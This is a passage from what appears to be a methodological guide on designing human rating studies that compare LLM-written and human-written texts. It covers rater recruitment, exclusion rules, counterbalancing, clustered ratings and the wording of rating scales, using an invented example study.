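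Clearer instructions can greatly improve agreement between raters. After Nakamura and colleagues sharpened the definitions for one task and added guidance on mixed cases, alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Discussion also helps. Two of Karpinska's teachers met to re-rate and then discuss 60 stories on which they had disagreed sharply. In about a fifth of cases, one of them disagreed with their own earlier score, and the two reached a consensus on 80% of the stories. Such meetings are a good way to improve instructions before a study, but raters who have settled their differences no longer give independent ratings.

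### Recruiting raters step by step

**Platform.** The platform determines whom researchers can reach and which criteria they can use to filter raters. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 53 had used Prolific and 47 Mechanical Turk. The invented team cannot easily contact the website's own readers, so it uses Prolific.

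**Eligibility.** *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recruited raters on Prolific and admitted only English-speaking adults in the United States who had at least an undergraduate degree and an approval rating (the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted) of 97% or more. Approval rating is a weak filter on Mechanical Turk, where clients seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers there have a rating of 98% or above. Location mattered more in their experiments. Workers with equally good records from countries where English is not the main language gave the human stories 3.45 for coherence, well below the other batches. However, some workers disguise their location. Requiring a degree would be a mistake for the invented team, whose website serves people with and without degrees, although it may bring in better readers. The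 team asks for adults in the website's home country who read general-interest articles at least once a week.

Belem and colleagues paid $4 for a task that took a median of 15 minutes, or $16 an hour. The invented team would pay about the same rate by giving each rater $5. Its raters read 10 answers of about 175 words each, which takes 13 or 14 minutes at a cautious reading speed of 130 words a minute, and the instructions and final questions take another five.

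**Pilot.** A few people then try the whole task, so that the researchers can time it and find out which instructions are confusing. They should not take part in the main study, because they have already seen the texts. If the task takes longer than expected, the researchers should raise the pay before the main study.

Some researchers give workers a qualification task before admitting them. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) gave 200 Mechanical Turk workers a short course on judging summaries, then three summaries to judge on six qualities. Workers passed if they matched the researchers' own answers with at most one mistake and followed a highlighted instruction to select particular answers. Only 26 passed, and 12 of these then completed a longer task of about an hour. The process cost $514, or about $42.80 for each worker kept. Most participants earned only the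 $1 fee for the first task, which the researchers list as $2 an hour.

Practice is useful even without a test. The teachers in Karpinska's study reported needing 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, while most workers rated only one or two. The invented team's raters score only 10 texts each, so they start with two practice answers that do not count.

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will answer correctly, such as an instruction inside a text to choose a particular option. In Zhang and colleagues' first task, 62 of the 200 workers failed an attention check, and excluding them raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41.

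Time checks can miss people who rush, because workers may accept several tasks at once and leave them open. Karpinska and colleagues found a worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story, but the gaps between that worker's submissions averaged 22 seconds, with a median of 13. Removing everyone with a median below 40 seconds cut about 42% of the ratings on average. On one day, this raised the average coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, a bigger change than the 0.29 gap between sources in the invented study.

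**Exclusion rules.** Researchers who choose such an influential threshold after seeing the ratings can steer the result toward the one they want, even unintentionally. They should fix the rules in advance and apply them before they know which source each rating belongs to. Fu and colleagues received 585 questionnaires from 98 people. Without looking at which system had produced which article, they dropped three people with incomplete sets, two who failed a check for duplicates or identity, and three who had answered implausibly fast or given the same answer throughout. That left 90 people and 540 questionnaires. They also repeated the analysis without the rules on speed and inconsistent answers. No system's overall score moved by more than 0.041, and the top three stayed in the same order.

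The hypothetical team excludes anyone who fails both attention checks or whose median time per answer is under 30 seconds, which would mean reading faster than about 350 words a minute. It excludes six of the first 60 raters and recruits six replacements who read the same texts, so that every answer still has 10 ratings. It pays all 66 people and reports these numbers. Many papers leave out such details. Of the 45 that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed, 32 did not report the qualifications required of workers and 35 did not report pay.

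### Careful raters or conforming raters?

Screening raters by comparing their judgements with someone else's can remove careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones with unusual opinions, especially when there is no correct answer. Belem and colleagues asked participants which of two texts, a human-written scientific finding or an LLM's rewrite of it, expressed a claim with more confidence. To enter the study, participants had to pick the majority's choice on at least four of five screening items. After nine further exclusions, 129 of the 138 recruits remained. Their agreement was still low (alpha of about 0.25), which the researchers attribute to the subjectivity of the task.

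Suppose that two kinds of equally careful people take such a test. The first kind share the majority's view on 90% of items, and the second kind on 70%. If their answers to the five items are independent, the probability of passing for the second kind is

5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.53

If a screening test passes about 92% of raters with common opinions and 54% of those with unusual ones, and the two groups are equally common among applicants, the first group will make up about 63% of those who pass. The remaining raters will agree more, so the study will look more reliable, but it will reflect less of the real variety among readers. If raters with unusual opinions also rate model-written texts differently, screening will shift the comparison between sources.

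Zhang and colleagues' results show that raters can agree closely without judging well. In the longer task, the workers they selected agreed with one another more than three researchers in text generation did (the highest kappa for any pair was 0.55 among the workers and 0.27 among the researchers). But the workers' ratings matched expert judgements less well than the team had hoped, and the team concluded that the workers needed further training in judging correctness. The workers may have agreed because they shared the same habits.

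Researchers can lower this risk by testing comprehension instead of opinion. The hypothetical team could ask raters what an answer recommends, which has a correct reply, and let them disagree about how clear the answer was. If researchers must test opinion, they can let a sample of the raters who fail do the task anyway and check whether including their ratings changes the gap between LLM and human text.

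### Raters who use LLMs to answer

Crowdworkers can now paste a text into a chatbot and submit its answer. Of the 100 experienced researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 had noticed LLM use in their data. The number affected is probably higher, since researchers may miss LLM use. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on LLMs to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

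All these figures concern written answers. Workers may be less tempted to use an LLM for ratings, because clicking a number takes little effort, but LLM use is also harder to spot in ratings. The signs that researchers mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each named by 28 of the 44. A numeric rating has no writing style to check, and a worker can pass a time check by waiting a little before submitting.

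Checking agreement between raters won't catch those who copy an LLM's answers either. In Belem and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 mini's answers had an average correlation of 0.47 with the human raters' consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average rater. Anyone who had copied the model's answers would have looked like a better rater than the average one.

This could seriously distort a comparison between human and model texts. An LLM judge can favour model texts far more strongly than human readers do, as Tutone and colleagues found with stories. Suppose that the invented team's readers really find the model's answers clearer by 0.10 points, and that a fifth of the raters pass the task to an LLM that puts those answers a full point ahead:

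observed gap = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.28 points

That is almost exactly the gap of 0.29 that the team found, and most of it would come from the LLM.

Of the 44 researchers who had noticed LLM use, 41 had expected it and 31 of those had taken precautions, most often warnings or attention checks. About a third had disabled copying and pasting, as Nakamura and colleagues did for their crowdworkers. These measures reduce LLM use but don't end it, because workers can still photograph the screen and current LLMs can pass ordinary attention checks. Showing the texts as images also makes LLM use harder, but it would exclude people who rely on screen readers.

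The team in the invented example disables copying and tells raters that it wants their own impressions. After the last rating, it asks whether they used an AI tool and promises full pay whatever they answer. It then calculates the clarity gap with and without the raters who say yes, although some who used a tool will not admit it.

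## How should texts be divided among raters?

The invented team has 60 answers and 60 raters. Reading all the answers would take a rater about 80 minutes, so each rater reads 10, and the team has to decide who reads which. That decision affects whether the 0.29-point gap reflects the texts or the raters who happened to read them, and how much evidence the 600 ratings provide.

### Random assignment

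With random assignment, the texts each rater reads are chosen by chance. Suppose instead that the first 30 people to sign up rated the human answers and the next 30 rated the model's. People who sign up early may be more experienced or in more of a hurry, and the effect on their ratings would look like a difference between the sources. Karpinska's batches of workers rated the same human stories differently on different days.

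Random assignment can still give one source more lenient raters by chance. But it does not systematically favour either source, and statistical tests can account for chance differences.

### Showing each rater one source

In a between-subjects design, each rater reads texts from only one source. Thirty of the invented team's raters would read 10 human answers each, and the other 30 would read 10 model answers each. No rater could compare the sources, and few would guess what the study was about.

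The drawback is that strictness varies from rater to rater, and the two groups contain different people. Suppose that raters' personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Even if the texts were equally clear, strictness alone would typically separate two groups of 30 by

0.4 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 0.10 points

which is about a third of the gap that the team found. Researchers sometimes correct for strictness afterwards by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. In a between-subjects design this would give every rater an average of zero, and therefore both sources too, so the correction would erase the difference that the study set out to measure.

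The groups may also use the scale differently because they read different texts. Birnbaum (1999) asked one group to rate how large the number 9 was and another to rate 221, both on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). The group that rated 9 gave the higher average. Birnbaum's explanation was that people who see a single number supply their own standard of comparison. Nine is large for a single-digit number, while 221 is small for a three-digit one.

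Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment and got the same result: the number 9 received an average rating of 6.10, and 221 received 4.51. But more than half of the people who rated 9 gave it a 9, which suggests that they had matched the number to the scale, and this was impossible for 221. When participants answered on a slider without numbers, the order reversed, and 221 averaged 3.79 while 9 averaged 2.61. The order also reversed on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

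Birnbaum's famous result therefore came from an unusually confusing scale, and raters of clarity are unlikely to make the same mistake. But his general warning still held on the slider, where Leong and colleagues found that raters gave 9 a higher average than 009 (2.43 against 1.94) and −2 a higher average than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The leading zeros make raters think of three-digit numbers, and the minus sign makes them think of negative ones.

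Something similar could happen with texts. A rater who has read ten well-organised answers may take good organisation for granted and give an ordinary answer a 3, while a rater who has read ten untidy ones might give it a 4. If the model's answers were the well-organised ones, a between-subjects design would understate its advantage. The experiments used numbers rather than texts, and Leong and colleagues note that researchers cannot always tell in advance which material will have this effect.

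### Showing each rater both sources

In a within-subjects design, each rater reads texts from both sources. A strict rater then marks down human and model texts alike, which leaves the difference between them unaffected. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, gives the resulting statistical efficiency as the general reason to prefer such designs. He lists their risks as practice, sensitisation and carry-over from one condition to the next.

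Raters get used to the scale as they go (practice) and may later become careless as they tire (fatigue). If all the human texts came first, either change would affect the comparison. One text can also affect the rating of the next (carry-over), as when an answer seems clearer because the one before it was muddled (contrast). Seeing both kinds of text draws attention to the difference between them (sensitisation), and a rater may then guess that the study is about AI and mark down whatever seems machine-written.

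Seeing texts side by side can also help raters notice real faults. Karpinska's workers gave GPT-2's stories relevance scores much closer to the teachers' low ones when they saw a human story beside each one. But visitors to the invented team's website will see one answer at a time, and may never notice a weakness that is obvious only next to a better answer.

Many studies use a mixed design, which varies one factor within raters and another between them. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to judge abstracts of research papers. Each person rated three abstracts from different papers: one original, one written by an LLM from the full paper, and one edited by an LLM. The researchers told about half of the participants how each abstract was produced and asked the others to guess. Disclosure had to vary between people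 because participants who know the sources cannot become uninformed again.

The researchers used a Latin square, in which each type of abstract appears equally often in each position, to keep order from favouring one type. They found no significant effect of order on the ratings or the guesses. This is mildly reassuring about fatigue, since the survey was designed to take an hour, but with three ratings per person the study could easily have missed a small effect.

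*The human-authorship halo* (2025) combines the factors in a similar way. Every participant compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions, but each group saw either correct labels, swapped labels or no labels. Anyone who had seen more than one of these arrangements might have realised that the researchers were manipulating the labels. The group without labels saw no mention of AI in the task.

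### A counterbalanced plan for the example

The invented team chooses a within-subjects design but does not want any rater to read two answers to the same question. A rater who has just learned from one answer why the sky is blue will find the next explanation easier to follow, whoever wrote it.

Counterbalancing solves this by varying the order and versions of texts across raters so that neither source has an advantage. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), which compares people with reasoning models, used it for one task of solving problems and three of grading solutions. The researchers divided 60 problems into four groups of 15 and drew each participant's problems for each task from a different group, so nobody saw the same problem twice. Half of the participants solved problems first and half graded first.

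The invented team randomly divides its 30 prompts into three blocks of ten and makes two lists for each block. List A has the human answers to five of the prompts and the model's answers to the other five, and list B swaps the sources.

| List | Human answers to prompts | Model answers to prompts | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1–5 | 6–10 | 10 |
| 1B | 6–10 | 1–5 | 10 |
| 2A | 11–15 | 16–20 | 10 |
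| 2B | 16–20 | 11–15 | 10 |
| 3A | 21–25 | 26–30 | 10 |
| 3B | 26–30 | 21–25 | 10 |

The 60 texts are divided into six lists of ten. Ten raters read each list, so every text gets ten ratings, which makes 600 ratings in total and 300 for each source. No list contains both texts for the same prompt, so no rater sees both.

Swapping the sources keeps differences between prompts from biasing the comparison. Suppose prompts 1 to 5 are hard to answer clearly, which lowers the rating of any answer to them by 0.4 points. This affects the human answers on list 1A and the model's answers on list 1B equally, so the effect cancels when the team combines the lists.

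The team shuffles the six lists for the first six raters, shuffles them again for the next six, and so on, so that each list gets ten raters. If it rolled a die to choose each rater's list instead, the number of raters on any one list would typically be off by about three. The team also gives each rater the ten texts in a new random order, so that neither source tends to come late, when raters are tired.

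Some evidence favours giving both texts for a prompt to the same rater. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems. They used these judgements to simulate thousands of smaller studies, and checked how often a repeated study confirmed the significant differences found in the first. In their English-German data, results were about twice as stable when one rater judged every translation of a document as when the assignment was unrestricted. Giving each rater the same number of texts from every system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, though usually less. The invented team plans to use this second method.

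The gain may not carry over to clarity ratings. A translator looking for errors can compare each translation with the original, but a reader judging clarity can't forget the first explanation when reading the second. Riley and colleagues also warn that their advice may apply less well to non-expert raters. If the invented team were asking raters to mark factual errors, the case for showing both answers to one person would be much stronger.

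They also recommend giving all raters equal amounts of work. Some platforms let workers rate as many texts as they like by default, so a few fast workers can supply most of the ratings. The evidence is mixed: the English-German results were more stable with equal workloads, but the English-Chinese results were more stable with very unequal ones. The researchers attribute the English-Chinese result to raters who disagreed a lot about individual documents. In the invented team's plan, everyone rates ten texts, which also simplifies the later analysis.

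### Why 600 ratings are not 600 independent observations

Two ratings are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Ratings of the same text are rarely independent, since people who read a muddled answer will tend to give it low scores. Ratings are clustered when they resemble one another because they share a text, a rater or a prompt.

The naive t of 3.4 is calculated as if the ten ratings of each answer were ratings of ten different answers. But the team has only 30 answers from each source, and these are a sample of the many that the freelancers and the model could have written. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) points out that researchers seldom account for this sampling when they show people examples of a category.

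The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the ratings in a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

ICC = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

An ICC of 0 means that ratings of the same text are no more alike than ratings of different texts, and an ICC of 1 means that everyone who reads a text gives it the same score. For clusters of m ratings, the design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

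design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With m = 10 ratings per text and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Averaging ten ratings of a text divides the variance due to individual raters (70% of the total) by ten but does not reduce the 30% due to differences between texts. The average therefore has 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37 times the variance of a single rating, compared with 0.10 if the ten ratings were independent.

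The 600 ratings are thus worth about 600 / 3.7 ≈ 162 independent ones. Because the standard error grows with the square root of the variance, the corrected statistic is

t = 3.4 / √3.7 ≈ 1.8

The p-value rises from 0.0008 to about 0.08, so the difference is no longer significant at the usual threshold. The average gap is still 0.29 points, but the team has much weaker evidence that it would hold for other answers. Comparing the 30 text averages for one source with the 30 for the other would give almost the same t statistic.

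The result depends heavily on the ICC, as this table for the invented data shows.

| ICC | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 600 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 316 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 214 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 162 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 109 | 1.4 |

A t of about 2 is the borderline for significance here. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which uses the same formula for students in seminar groups, reports that most ICCs in practice fall between 0 and 0.20, with a very wide range. The ICC of 0.3 in the invented study is an assumption, and a real team would estimate it from its own ratings.

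### Ratings that share a rater

This formula accounts only for clustering by text. In the invented study, ratings are also clustered by rater and prompt, and the effect of clustering by rater depends on the design.

With the standard deviation of 0.4 points assumed above, differences in rater strictness account for about 15% of the total variance in the invented ratings. In a between-subjects design where each rater also supplies ten ratings, this would raise the design effect from 3.7 to about 5 (1 + 9 × 0.30 + 9 × 0.15) and lower t to about 1.5. In the counterbalanced plan, strictness cancels out because each rater scores five texts from each source.

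Differences in taste don't cancel out. Some raters like the model's style more than others do, so the gap between sources varies from rater to rater. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) studied the equivalent problem in neuroscience, where researchers apply different treatments to samples from the same animal. In its simulations, ignoring differences between animals in the size of the effect could raise the false positive rate from 5% to 20–50%. When animals differed only in their general level, which corresponds to a rater's strictness, ignoring this did not add false positives but could make real effects harder to detect.

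With few raters, personal taste can create a sizeable gap between two sources that are equally good on average. Suppose that the gap between the scores a rater gives the two sources varies across raters with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 60 raters, taste would typically move the average gap by 0.5 / √60 ≈ 0.06 points. With three raters, it would move it by 0.5 / √3 ≈ 0.29 points, as much as the gap in the invented study. Collecting more ratings from the same three people would not reduce this error, but a test that treats all ratings as independent would tend to give smaller and smaller p-values for the resulting gap.

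Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured this risk for studies of automatic summaries. They first surveyed 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced a summarisation system and evaluated it with human raters. Only 26 of the 95 rating studies in these papers fully described how the summaries were divided among raters. Over half of the papers included no statistical analysis of the ratings. Those that tested for significance mostly used t-tests or analysis of variance (a related method for comparing several averages), and both assume independence.

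They then ran their own experiments with 100 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four by different systems and one reference summary from the data set. The researchers divided the articles into 20 blocks of five, and three raters recruited through Prolific judged all 25 summaries in a block. No rater judged more than one block, so an experiment needed 60 raters and produced 1,500 judgements. Coherence and repetition were tested in separate experiments, using both a seven-point Likert item and ranking for each.

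Raters agreed only weakly about individual summaries (alpha was 0.22 for Likert ratings of coherence), but the average scores for whole systems were very consistent. When the researchers repeatedly split the data into halves that shared no raters or articles, the systems' scores in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.96. The best system, BART, scored 5.25 for coherence, significantly higher than the reference summaries' 4.33.

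To estimate false positives, Steen and Markert fitted a statistical model to the Likert ratings. The model included how much raters differed in strictness and in which systems they preferred, and how much the articles differed. They then used it to generate artificial ratings that kept these differences but in which no system was better overall. Any significant difference between systems in these ratings is a false positive, so a sound test would find one in only about 5% of trials.

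They simulated studies of 100 articles with three judgements per summary and varied the number of raters from 3 to 300. When three raters judged everything, tests that ignored the shared raters found a significant difference in about 40% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 raters, as in their own experiments, the rate was still about three percentage points too high. It fell to 5% only when each rater judged a single article and the researchers averaged the ratings for each article. The exact figures depend on how much these raters disagreed, but the study design they simulated is common. Expert evaluations are especially prone to this error, because researchers often hire only two or three experts and have them rate everything.

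The simulations also showed that, for the same number of judgements, studies detected real differences more often when they covered more articles with one rater per summary. Riley and colleagues found the same for translations, where rating a full set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. By this standard, ten ratings per text is a lot. But to collect 300 single ratings of human texts, the invented team would need 300 human answers, and hiring freelancers to write them would cost far more than hiring raters.

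Steen and Markert suggest two ways to analyse clustered ratings correctly. One is a mixed-effects model, which estimates differences among raters and among texts along with the difference between sources. The other is to average the ratings within each block, which gives independent values for a simpler test as long as no rater or article appears in two blocks. Their design provides 20 such blocks. The invented team's plan has only three, which is too few for a useful test, so the team will need a model that accounts for raters, texts and prompts together.

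## How should the questions and the rating scale be written?

Each rater in the invented study will read ten answers and see one question about clarity under each. The team still has to word the question and choose the possible replies. If the question is vague, raters will judge different things, and a badly chosen scale can hide a difference that raters notice.

### What to ask raters to judge

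Relevance is how well a text addresses its prompt, clarity is how easy it is to understand, and informativeness is how much information it gives. Rating them separately makes sense only if a text can score high on one and low on another, as these invented answers to "Why does bread go stale?" do.

| Answer | Relevance | Clarity | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bread goes stale because its starch changes." | High | High | Low |
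| "Amylopectin retrogradation, with concurrent migration of crumb moisture to the crust, increases firmness." | High | Low | High |
| "To bake bread, mix flour, water, salt and yeast, let the dough rise for two hours and bake it for 35 minutes." | Low | High | High |

A recipe given in answer to an unrelated question is informative only if any information counts. Many researchers mean information that the reader needed, so an irrelevant answer can't score high. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017), crowdworkers judged whether a sentence gave "all the useful information" in the data that a program had to put into words, which is a question about completeness. A scale can also run from "not enough" information to "too much", with the best reply in the middle. An average near the middle of this scale could mean that everyone found the amount right, or that half the raters found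 it too small and half too large.

Researchers have long used the names of text qualities inconsistently. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 478 evaluations of individual qualities in 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019. The papers used 204 names for what the reviewers judged to be 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" covered 15 different qualities or combinations of qualities, "readability" covered 10, and "clarity" and "informativeness" covered four each. For 279 of the 478 evaluations, the paper did not define the quality, and for 311 it did not report the question that raters answered.

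The figure of 71 is rough, because the reviewers often disagreed in a trial of their method about which quality a paper had measured. Alpha was only 0.25 even among the five reviewers who agreed most. But this disagreement supports the review's main complaint, since it suggests that specialists cannot tell from a paper what its raters judged.

*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) has since proposed standard names and definitions for 111 qualities. It separates clarity from three similar qualities. Understandability is whether a reader can understand the text at all, while clarity is whether the text is easy to understand. Readability is how easy the text is to read, which formulas such as the Flesch score estimate from the length of words and sentences. Fluency is how well the text flows, so a string of very short, repetitive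 sentences can be readable without being fluent.

These distinctions can change a study's result. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) collected answers to search queries from hired writers and GPT-4o, both using the same web passages. The human answers had Flesch scores around 50, about high-school level, while the GPT-4o answers centred slightly above 20, which is college level or harder. Yet when raters chose which of two answers was easier to follow, GPT-4o's answers averaged 3.9 on a 1-to-6 scale calculated from these choices, and the human answers averaged 3.1. Using the Flesch score to measure clarity would have led to the opposite conclusion.

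Raters may also miss distinctions that researchers have carefully defined. Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, gave 20 people definitions of ten qualities. In interviews afterwards, participants said that some pairs, such as readability and fluency, overlapped and were hard to tell apart. Nine of the 20 had trouble judging whether a text was "honest", partly because they did not know what its author intended. Before the study, researchers can test a set of dimensions by trying to write texts, like the bread answers, that are high on one dimension and low on another. If they can't do this for a pair of dimensions, raters probably won't separate the two either.

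### Repairing a clarity question

Suppose that the invented team's first draft reads:

> How clear and well written is this text? 1 2 3 4 5

If one question covers both clarity and interest, a rater who finds an answer easy to understand but dull has no good reply. Such double-barrelled questions are common. In the 2017 study above, raters judged overall quality "in terms of its grammatical correctness and fluency", and Howcroft and colleagues found fifty questions that combined two or more qualities. Raters may weigh the parts differently and so disagree for reasons unrelated to the texts.

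The draft also leaves the numbers unexplained. A German rater might take 1 as the best mark, as it is in German schools. And "clear" could refer to the wording, the structure or the strength of the argument, for this rater or for readers in general. A better version is:

> How easy or hard was it for you to understand this answer? Please ignore whether you agree with it or find it interesting.
>
> 1 Very hard
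> 2 Fairly hard
> 3 Neither easy nor hard
> 4 Fairly easy
> 5 Very easy

The new question is about an experience the rater has just had. It still measures whether raters feel they understood, and they can be mistaken, since a smooth explanation may leave readers with a false idea of the subject. To find out whether people actually understood a text, researchers can ask comprehension questions instead. Belz and colleagues cite a study in which crowdworkers answered such questions after reading medical information written by LLMs.

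The team could also have asked raters how far they agree with the statement "This answer is easy to understand". Strictly, only this version is a Likert item, but many researchers use the name for both. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which is called acquiescence. This would probably not favour either source, because it would raise the ratings of both, but it would push the ratings towards the top of the scale. Disagreement can also be ambiguous, because someone who disagrees that an answer is "very clear" may find it fairly clear or very unclear. In the papers that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, 207 evaluations used direct ratings and 48 used agreement statements, but this only shows which format researchers prefer. Most of the evidence against agreement statements comes from opinion surveys, and it may apply less to judgements of a text that the rater has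 just read.

### Points, midpoint and labels

Van der Lee and colleagues recommend seven-point scales with clear verbal labels for most tasks. They cite experiments published between 1956 and 2000, before LLMs existed, in which ratings became more reliable and separated items better as the number of points rose to about seven. Adding more points did not improve reliability further.

The number of points on the scale matters less when many people rate each text. The average of three five-point ratings can take only 13 different values, but the average of ten can take 41, so the invented team's ten raters per answer largely make up for a coarse scale. The team keeps five points because it can find five labels that raters will easily tell apart.

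A scale with an odd number of points has a midpoint, which raters may choose because the text is middling, they are unsure or they want to move on. An even number forces them to lean one way. Gienapp and colleagues offered a neutral reply in most of their comparisons. When three of the researchers judged 30 pairs that had divided the crowdworkers, they chose the neutral reply more often than the crowdworkers, who tended to avoid it. This is only slight evidence from a different task, but it suggests that raters don't always use a midpoint when it fits. The invented team keeps its midpoint because some answers are neither easy nor hard. "Neither easy nor hard" is a better label than "neutral" because it describes the text rather than the rater's state of mind.

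Some researchers label only the ends of a scale. Belz and colleagues give the example of a clarity question that runs from 1 (unclear) to 7 (very clear). Because "unclear" is weaker than "very clear", raters have to guess whether a 4 means "neither" or "somewhat clear". Labelling every point removes this doubt, although it does not make the steps between points equal.

The label for each point on the scale can be a full description, called an anchor. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) includes an anchored fluency scale written for LLM judges. A 5 is for text that is entirely fluent and grammatical, a 4 allows minor flaws with almost no effect, and a 3 allows some obvious grammatical errors. Nearly all texts by current models would earn a 5 on this scale. Anchors are useful only if they describe differences that occur among the texts in the study.

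Example texts are another kind of anchor. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest a practice round with very good and very bad texts, so that raters settle on a standard before they rate the real ones. The invented team writes both practice answers itself, one easy to follow and one hard, because if the easy one came from the model, raters might learn to treat the model's style as the standard for clarity.

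Raters can disagree even when a scale has good anchors. In a small trial, Gienapp and colleagues had crowdworkers rate single answers on scales with four labelled points. The scale for depth, for example, ran from "very basic" to "very detailed", with descriptions of both extremes. Alpha was only 0.21, even after the researchers removed the least reliable raters.

### One question or several

The team could average the replies to several questions about clarity, such as how often raters had to reread a sentence and how easily they could explain the answer to a friend. Van der Lee and colleagues doubt that a single rating can capture a complex quality. They cite research that supports single items only for qualities that are simple, clear and one-dimensional. With several items, researchers can also calculate Cronbach's alpha, which, unlike Krippendorff's, measures how closely one person's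 replies to the items go together.

More items improve the comparison between sources less than one might expect. In the invented study, differences between texts make up 30% of the variance of a rating, and averaging over ten raters reduces only the other 70%. Suppose that 20 of those 70 percentage points are slips specific to a single question, such as a misread word or a careless click. Three items would cut the slips to a third:

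variance of a text's average = 0.30 + (0.50 + 0.20 / 3) / 10 ≈ 0.36

That is barely below the 0.37 for a single question, because most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of texts. Additional questions mainly help by covering the quality better. The invented team asks one question because it cares about one simple thing, ease of understanding, but it therefore cannot check that question against others.

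Researchers who use several items sometimes reverse one, as in "This answer was hard to follow". They then subtract the reply from 6 on a five-point scale, so that high scores always mean clear texts. A rater who clicks 5 for everything will contradict himself, and researchers can spot the problem. But attentive people sometimes miss the reversal too. If a tenth of the invented team's raters did so, they would score a text that deserves 3.40 as 2.60, and one that deserves 3.69 as 2.31:

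average for human texts = 0.9 × 3.40 + 0.1 × 2.60 = 3.32

average for model texts = 0.9 × 3.69 + 0.1 × 2.31 ≈ 3.55

The gap on that item would fall from 0.29 to about 0.23. Attention checks catch careless raters without this side effect, so a short questionnaire gains little from a reversed item.

### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when so many texts get the top rating that the scale can't separate good texts from very good ones. Suppose the raters in the invented study had been more generous and had rated every text one point higher, except where they had already given it a 5. The human average would rise from 3.40 to 4.25 and the model's from 3.69 to 4.46. The gap would shrink from 0.29 to 0.21, although the raters' opinions of the two sources would differ as much as before. The model's average would rise less because more of its ratings were already 5s (23% against 15%).

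In the study by Popp and colleagues, five of the eight texts were coherent answers to the same question. One group of five raters judged readability with a yes or no, and all of them rated all five answers readable. Another group rated the same answers from 1 to 5, and the averages ran from 4.2 to 5.0. The yes-or-no format could not show any difference among these answers, and the best one had already reached the top of the five-point scale. With so few raters, the differences among the averages may be due to chance.

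Better models make the problem more common. Yang and colleagues found that human evaluations of dialogue systems and summaries increasingly leave out fluency and informativeness. For dialogue, they suggest this is probably because modern LLMs do well on both.

A pilot will show whether ratings cluster at the top of the scale. If they do, researchers can add labels there, such as "very easy" and "could hardly have been easier", even if the scale then has more positive than negative labels. They can also have raters judge a quality on which the texts still differ, or ask them to compare texts directly. Harder prompts would also spread the ratings, but they would change the kind of writing the study covers.

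### When one impression colours the rest

Raters who like a text may rate it higher on every question, which psychologists call the halo effect. Suppose that model and human answers are equally relevant, but raters like the model's answers better by half a point, and each point of liking adds 0.4 to their other ratings. The model would then lead on relevance by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 points. A team that reported separate wins on relevance, clarity and informativeness might have measured the same overall preference three times.

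High correlations between dimensions are a warning sign of a halo effect, but they don't prove one on their own, because good writers may well produce texts that are both clear and relevant. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports correlations for existing human ratings from six text-generation tasks. Most were below 0.5, but the correlation was 0.76 between the interestingness and enjoyability of dialogue, and 0.69 between the fluency and adequacy of translations. Gienapp and colleagues found correlations between 0.18 and 0.57 among their seven dimensions, the highest being between breadth and depth of coverage.

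Van der Lee and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment that is better evidence because it changed how raters saw the questions. Ratings of different qualities were less correlated when raters judged each quality separately than when they saw all the questions together. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a contest between text generators that also separated the questions. Crowdworkers judged quality with the source data in view and, in a separate task, judged naturalness without it, so a factual error that they could spot only by checking the data could not lower the naturalness ratings.

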